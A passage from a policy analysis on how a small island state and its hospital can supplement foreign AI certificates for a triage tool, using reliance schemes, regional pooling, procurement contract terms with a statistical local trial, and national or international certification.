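No published study has compared AI failures in companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificates are only about two years old, and the data would be hard to get. Viswanathan and colleagues used an annual survey of nearly 230,000 American workplaces, which private employers must answer by law. No country collects data on AI errors that way. Researchers would also need certifiers to share their clients' names and certification dates, as ten did for the safety study.

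The workplace studies are the closest available evidence, and they give some reason for optimism because auditing a firm's procedures can be associated with fewer injuries even when the audit sets no target. But a factory's managers see an injury when it happens, while the maker of a triage tool may never learn that a patient the tool ranked as able to wait had a heart attack at home. Even with better procedures, the company would have less information to act on.

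### Which features go with safety

Certificates perform best where someone other than the certifier counts the harm. Insurers and government surveys record workplace injuries, and insurers pay claims for hacked computers, so their figures would eventually show if a certificate had no effect. The count also has to be hard to manipulate, and Alberta's count of lost-time injuries was not. Deaths and missed heart attacks are harder to reclassify than days off work.

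Good evidence also supports unannounced checks. Workplaces that California officials chose at random for safety inspections had injury rates 9.4% lower and injury costs 26% lower than similar workplaces that were not inspected, according to *OSHA Inspections* (2012), a summary of research by Michael Toffel and David Levine. The 9.4% estimate is smaller than the 20% for OHSAS 18001 but more trustworthy, because the workplaces did not choose to take part. The inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines, so a private certifier making surprise visits might achieve less. In Gujarat, surprise visits by engineers exposed auditors whose reports had looked normal for years.

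Published failures also let outsiders judge the certifier. Port inspectors' lists let a shipowner compare classification societies, and Edelman could expose TRUSTe only because someone else had tested the same websites. New York had published audits but no reliable list of the employers that needed one, so a missing audit could mean that the employer was exempt or that it was hiding the result.

The case for these features rests mostly on comparisons between very different schemes. Apart from the Gujarat experiment, which changed several things at once, no study has varied how auditors work under the same certificate to see which version tracked safety better.

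The triage tool's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has none of these features. Its EU certificate is a little better, since the maker faces occasional unannounced audits and must report serious incidents in Europe. Neither certificate requires anyone to count missed heart attacks on the island.

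## What can a small state do beyond accepting the certificate?

No one is required to count the heart attacks the triage tool misses on the island, but the government or the hospital could arrange for someone to do it. A small state can supplement a foreign certificate in five main ways, which differ in how many people they need.

| Option | Real case | Who does the work | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
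| Structured reliance | Singapore's device reviews | At least one full-time official, with a law behind the job | A local decision, and a check that the product is the one approved abroad |
| Pooling | The Caribbean Regulatory System | A few reviewers for a whole region, and a contact in each country | Expert review that no member could afford alone |
| Contract terms | Amsterdam's standard terms for algorithms | A purchasing officer, a lawyer, and a nurse for about four days | Rights against the seller, and results from local patients |
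| National scheme | Malta's AI certification programme | A national authority and private auditors | Auditors the state can strike off |
| International recognition | The money-laundering "grey list" | Diplomats, and regulators who can pass an outside review | Assurance about the seller's home country |

### Reliance that ends in a decision

WHO's guidance leaves the decision with the relying authority. PAHO's *Toolkit for the Establishment of a Medical Products Regulatory System* (2025), written for small states that import their medicines, sets out the tasks this involves. Someone has to follow foreign regulators' decisions, verify that the imported product is identical to the approved one, issue a local authorisation, and keep a list of authorised products and their labels. For a very low-risk product, checking that it is on sale in a trusted country may be enough. PAHO advises small states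 not to spend money inspecting foreign factories.

It also recommends having at least one full-time person to monitor products after sale, and a stand-in. A reporting system without such a person can do harm, because people lose trust when nobody acts on their reports, and the regulator may be liable for a danger that was reported to it.

Reliance works better when the foreign assessor shares its reasoning as well as its conclusion. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* covers sharing assessment and inspection reports. WHO runs such a scheme for diagnostic tests it has already assessed. According to WHO, 41 national authorities have joined, and 38 products have gone through national registration in an average of 71 days. A European notified body has no similar arrangement with an island's health ministry, so the ministry would have to get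 the report from the manufacturer.

Singapore has had to decide exactly how much weight to give foreign approvals of medical devices. Its Health Sciences Authority (HSA) accepts approvals from the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, and from the EU's notified bodies, according to HSA's *Registration overview of medical devices*. HSA's *Fees and turnaround time for medical devices* gives the following figures for Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes.

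| Route | Foreign approval required | Working days | Fee (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 220 | 6,250 |
| Abridged | One | 160 | 3,900 |
| Expedited | Two, or one with a clean record | 120 | 3,340 |

For a clean record, *Register Class C medical device via expedited route*, from Singapore's HSA, requires at least three years on sale in the approving country, no reported deaths or serious injuries worldwide in the last three years, and no open recalls. European and Australian approvals count on this route only if the approving body reviewed the device itself. If Australia registered a device because Europe had already approved it, Singapore does not count the registration as a second approval.

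HSA relies less on foreign approval for the highest-risk devices. Pacemakers and joint replacements cannot take the expedited route. On the abridged route, a device in Class D, the highest risk class, still needs a risk analysis and summaries of its design tests, preclinical studies and clinical evaluation, according to HSA's *Register Class D medical device via abridged route*.

One foreign approval therefore cuts the waiting time for a Class C device by only about a quarter and the fee by a little over a third. Singapore evidently still does a good deal of work on devices that Europe has passed, although waiting time does not directly measure staff time. Singapore has about six million people and a long-established regulator, so the island could not copy its abridged review.

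A small state could copy the clean-record rule, since an official can search foreign recall databases without understanding the technology. But the rule, like waiting for other countries to try a device first, suits products that stay the same. Singapore is more lenient with some software and registers certain standalone medical mobile applications as soon as the company applies.

Other countries now rely on Singapore in turn. After a six-month pilot that ended in February 2026, Malaysia's device regulator, the MDA, continued to accept Singapore's registrations as grounds for a shorter review. A Malaysian approval could therefore depend on Singapore's review of summaries of a file that only a notified body had read in full. Each step saves work, but a mistake by the notified body could pass through all of them.

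### A reviewer shared by fifteen countries

Caribbean states have already pooled this work for medicines. Health ministers adopted a regional medicines policy in 2011 and agreed in 2014 to create the Caribbean Regulatory System, a small unit inside the region's public health agency, CARPHA. It opened in 2016 and assessed its first products in 2017.

*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) describes a shared review of medicines for Caribbean governments. Companies apply voluntarily, and the medicine must already have approval from a listed authority, such as WHO or the American, European, Canadian or Brazilian regulator. Pharmacists verify that the product matches the approved version in formula, packaging, approved uses and manufacturing site. They then read summaries of the clinical evidence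 and the factory's inspection certificates, and check whether the medicine stays stable in a hot, very humid climate. If they recommend it, each government decides for itself, ideally within 60 days.

The climate check is a good model for reviewing AI. A medicine that keeps for three years in a German pharmacy might not last that long in a Caribbean one, and an AI tool tested in Europe might also work less well there. A reviewer shared by several small states could accept Europe's findings on a triage tool's security and record-keeping, and spend its own time testing how well the tool works with Creole speech and for diabetic patients.

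For its first few years the unit had one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers, so one resignation could delay medicines for 17 million people. Its median approval time rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The full-time post was empty from December 2017 to March 2018, and the applications that year were also harder, because fewer of the products came through WHO. By the second half of 2018 the reviews were back to their earlier speed.

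By June 2025 the unit had a programme manager, a technical officer and an administrative assistant, according to *CARPHA Strengthens Medicine and Vaccine Oversight Across the Caribbean* (2025), in the Saint Lucian newspaper The Voice. The unit had recommended 353 products and passed 742 safety reports to governments. Companies must get its approval for any change to a recommended product or risk losing the recommendation. A frequently updated triage tool needs this sort of rule.

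Governments have used the recommendations unevenly. Guyana has registered 164 of the recommended products, Haiti five and the Bahamas two. These counts understate the benefit, because the Bahamas' chief pharmacist also credits the unit with helping the country choose safe COVID-19 vaccines from many donors. But a recommendation has little effect in a country with no legal process to receive it. Devex's *Better together* cites an estimate by CARPHA staff that roughly a quarter of the agency's member states had procedures for authorising medicines.

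Rian Extavour, who manages the unit, described another limit in DIA Global Forum's interview *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023). The staff in Port of Spain depend on information from the countries and cannot investigate on the ground. Extavour would ideally like a safety officer in every state. Doctors in private practice sometimes hear about a bad reaction that is recorded only in the patient's file, so the unit put reporting forms online and sends each report to the right government. One company used the system to report a fake version of its COVID-19 medicine. The unit put the company in touch with the local regulator, which began to clamp down on unauthorised imports.

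The unit has reviewed some COVID-19 test kits but not medical devices in general, so nobody in Port of Spain would examine the triage tool. National regulators may take on such reviews. PAHO's *Barbados approves the creation of the Barbados Medical Products Authority* (2026) reports that Barbados passed a law in 2026 to create its own authority for medicines, devices and other health products.

#### A Caribbean body for AI

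The Caribbean AI Task Force proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with shared oversight bodies that would pool the region's regulatory talent and carry out risk assessments "that no single state can afford alone". It would rather use an existing institution than create a new one, because established institutions outlast changes of government. Before a public body uses an AI system, somebody should assess how well the system performs across Caribbean languages, dialects and demographic groups.

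The Task Force deliberately left out costs, but the German figure gives a rough idea of them. If CARICOM's roughly 18 million people each contributed what a German resident will pay for specialist staff at the Bundesnetzagentur, the region would have nearly €800,000 a year, enough for several good examiners. But more than half of those people live in Haiti. The 7.1 million in the English- and Dutch-speaking countries would raise about €310,000, which might pay for three or four people, about the size of the medicines unit.

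The Task Force also recommends mutual recognition with other groups of small states, such as the Pacific Islands Forum, to share the cost of developing standards. Mutual recognition helps only if at least one member does its own examinations. If ten governments without examiners agreed to accept each other's approvals, all ten might still be relying on one German certificate, while appearing to give it the backing of ten governments. A rule like Singapore's, which doesn't count mutual-recognition approvals on its expedited route, would prevent this.

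### Terms for the triage tool

A small state can set requirements for AI sellers by contract, without passing a new law. The City of Amsterdam published standard terms for buying algorithms in 2020, and European public buyers later used them as a basis for model clauses on AI. The Task Force also recommends that Caribbean governments make sellers commit to basic transparency and auditability. The following draft for the island hospital addresses gaps left by the certificates in its folder.

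1. **Scope and version.** The seller confirms that the listed certificates cover version 4.2 of the tool, the servers it runs on, and its use on adults and children in an emergency department. The seller will list anything they do not cover.
2. **Reports.** Before signature, and after every later audit, the seller will give the hospital the full audit or assessment report, the statement of applicability and its own accuracy results. The hospital may show them to the health ministry and to an adviser bound by confidentiality.
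3. **Changes.** The seller will give 30 days' notice of any change to the tool, or to a model it depends on, that could alter a patient's ranking. It may make an urgent safety repair at once if it tells the hospital the same day.
4. **Incidents.** If the seller reports a serious incident or a corrective action to any regulator in the world, it will send the hospital a copy within two working days.
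5. **Certificates.** The seller will tell the hospital within two working days if a certifier suspends, narrows or withdraws a certificate, or refuses to renew one.
6. **Local trial.** Before the hospital pays, and again after any change under clause 3, the tool must rank 181 past urgent cases and 200 past routine cases from the hospital's records. It may rank no more than four of the urgent cases as able to wait, and no more than 40 of the routine ones as urgent.
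7. **Stopping.** The hospital may turn the tool off at any time, and pays nothing while it is off because of a failed trial or a notice under clauses 3 to 5. The seller will keep a record of which version ranked each patient, and will give the hospital a copy on request.

Under Clause 2, the seller agrees to let its confidential audit reports be shared. Clause 4 is meant to prevent the problem described in the Implant Files, where warnings about a device did not reach every country that used it. European law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents in Europe, so the seller would only have to email the island a copy of each report.

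The numbers in clause 6 come from a simple calculation. If the tool misses a share p of urgent patients, its chance of missing no more than four out of 181 is:

P(pass) = Σ C(181, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(181 − k), for k from 0 to 4

C(181, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 181. The chance of passing is about 96% for a tool that misses 1% of urgent patients, 37% for one that misses 3%, and 5% for one that misses 5%. A trial of fifty cases would separate these tools much less well. The limit on routine cases stops a tool from passing by calling everyone urgent, and the hospital should set that limit to suit its number of beds.

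At five minutes a case, the trial would take a nurse about 32 hours. The old notes are a nurse's summary, probably in English, so the trial would miss how patients describe their own symptoms. Some cases should therefore be worded as a patient would have put them, in Creole and with details missing. A patient whom staff sent home and who had a heart attack the next day should count as urgent, even if the case was recorded as non-urgent.

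Clause 3 is probably the hardest to get. If the seller rents the underlying model, it may not hear about a change before the hospital does, and it can't keep an old version running after the model's developer retires it. The hospital would then have to turn the tool off until it had repeated the trial, so its nurses would still need to know how to rank patients without it.

If the ministry published these terms, private clinics could copy them. Switzerland's requirement that foreign makers have a local representative also covers private buyers, but a state would have to pass a law to adopt it.

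### Malta's own certificate

Malta tried to build a national certification scheme. In 2018 its parliament passed laws that set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) and allowed it to certify "innovative technology arrangements". At first these were mainly blockchain systems, which are shared digital ledgers like the one behind bitcoin, at a time when the government was promoting the country as a home for blockchain companies.

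In October 2019 the authority announced that it would extend the scheme to AI. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), a consultation document, called the result "the world's first national AI certification programme". Certification would be voluntary. The authority would first review the applicant's plans and check whether the people in charge were of good repute. If satisfied, it would issue a letter of intent, and the applicant would hire a private systems auditor from the authority's register. The authority would rely on the auditor's opinion about whether the system met reasonable standards. A certificate would last two years, and some material changes would need the authority's prior approval.

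This design let a country of about half a million people run a technical scheme without employing many technical staff. Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies* names the registered auditors as PwC, KPMG, BDO Technology Advisory, STIS Group and Fact Technologies. The authority required each auditor to have subject specialists to call on, and expected at least two. Anyone could check that an auditor's own certificate was genuine, because the authority recorded a timestamp for it on the bitcoin blockchain. A bigger risk than forgery was that the applicant still chose and hired the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, although the authority could refuse to register a bad auditor.

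OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, lists Malta's programme as "Inactive – initiative complete". Neither this entry nor MDIA's *Recognitions*, the authority's page of current services, gives the number of AI systems that Malta certified. The services on the MDIA page include registration for auditors, a graded framework for assessing technology, and a sandbox where companies can develop products under supervision, but no certificate specifically for AI. The lack of a published total is a bad sign for a programme announced as a world first, though it doesn't prove that the total was zero.

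Customers abroad were less likely to recognise a voluntary Maltese certificate than an ISO certificate or a CE mark. After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a company could also expect to need an EU assessment later. Preparing for that made more sense than paying for a certificate that might count only in Malta.

The AI Act requires every member state to supervise the AI systems on its market, as well as vet notified bodies. Malta has given the Digital Innovation Authority a leading role, alongside its data protection commissioner. The authority will be able to demand a foreign seller's documents and, in some cases, access to its training data. Member states can also call on a panel of independent experts set up under the Act, possibly for a fee. Malta therefore gets more power over a German triage tool as one of 27 supervisors than it could have had by issuing its own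 certificate, but small states outside the EU do not have this option.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a global version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether a country's rules and enforcement for civilian AI met agreed minimum standards, and would certify the country rather than its companies. Each certified country would regulate its own developers. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

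The island would benefit as an importer. A purchasing officer who could not judge a triage tool would at least know that a competent public authority with the power to punish oversaw the seller's home market. But without an AI regulator, the island might itself fail the examination, and its few software companies could then lose their export markets because the government lacked staff.

Small states have already faced this kind of pressure in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Malta was on the list from June 2021 to June 2022 and the Cayman Islands from February 2021 to October 2023. Both made reforms to get off it, but both had large financial industries that paid for the extra supervisors. Most small states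 have no AI industry that could pay for AI supervisors. No government has yet set up the organisation that Trager and colleagues described.

Governments are cooperating on tests in the meantime. Ten founding members, including Singapore, Kenya, the EU and the United States, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested two open models in ten languages, among them Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safety behaviour and the reliability of automatic graders both differed between languages. The exercise did not cover Haitian Creole or any other Caribbean language. Malta, Cyprus and Estonia have a link to the network through the EU, but no country on the World Bank's list of small states is a member in its own right. A Caribbean regional body could offer recordings and native-speaking graders, which the large members lack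 and which would cost far less than an institute.

Singapore and Rwanda have also published advice for countries that cannot build institutes. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, a law firm's summary, the 2024 AI Playbook for Small States collects policy examples from around the world. It encourages governments to build on existing regulations, train staff and use practical testing tools, but it does not provide testers. Singapore offers its own testing software, AI Verify, for free. An official using it still needs access to the model, suitable test data and enough knowledge of statistics to interpret the result.

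### Will sellers put up with it?

The main objection to all this is that small buyers have little leverage. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) found this problem with medicines. Large manufacturers may ignore a small market, and most of the trade goes through distributors and wholesalers, who may be unable or unwilling to comply when a government raises its standards. Supply then suffers. A company reselling the triage tool from Miami might not have the audit report that clause 2 requires, or any way to get it.

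Leverage matters less if the hospital asks for things the seller already has, such as the audit reports, incident notices and certificate updates that exist for European customers. The local trial needs little from the seller except a test account, and the hospital can turn the tool off without anyone's help. If the seller refuses to hand over the audit report, the hospital could offer to read it on a shared screen. I would give up the 30 days' notice before giving up the trial.

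Buyers can also act together. Several Eastern Caribbean governments have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s to get better prices. If CARICOM's fifteen members used the same AI terms, a seller's lawyers would need to read them only once, and a seller that refused them would lose fifteen possible customers. The members would need only to agree on a document, not to set up a regional regulator.

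Pooling is also slow. The Caribbean medicines unit took six years to go from a regional policy to its first assessments, and in March 2025 health ministries were still discussing how to make it a more efficient regional regulator, according to PAHO (2025). An AI body on the same timetable would open in the 2030s. Hospitals can share results in the meantime. If the nurses in Castries have run 381 old cases through version 4.2, their colleagues in Bridgetown could have the figures the next day and would need to test only what differs in their own hospital. The Task Force already recommends sharing the findings of public-sector AI pilots across the region.

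Extra demands may still drive some sellers away, and how much that matters depends on what the buyer would use instead. Patients may have no substitute for a missing antibiotic, so Preston and colleagues are right to worry about supply. But if the triage company leaves, the island's nurses will keep ranking patients themselves, so the hospital can reasonably insist on the trial. It would have less reason to insist on one for software that sorts its invoices, where an ISO certificate and a month's free use might be enough.
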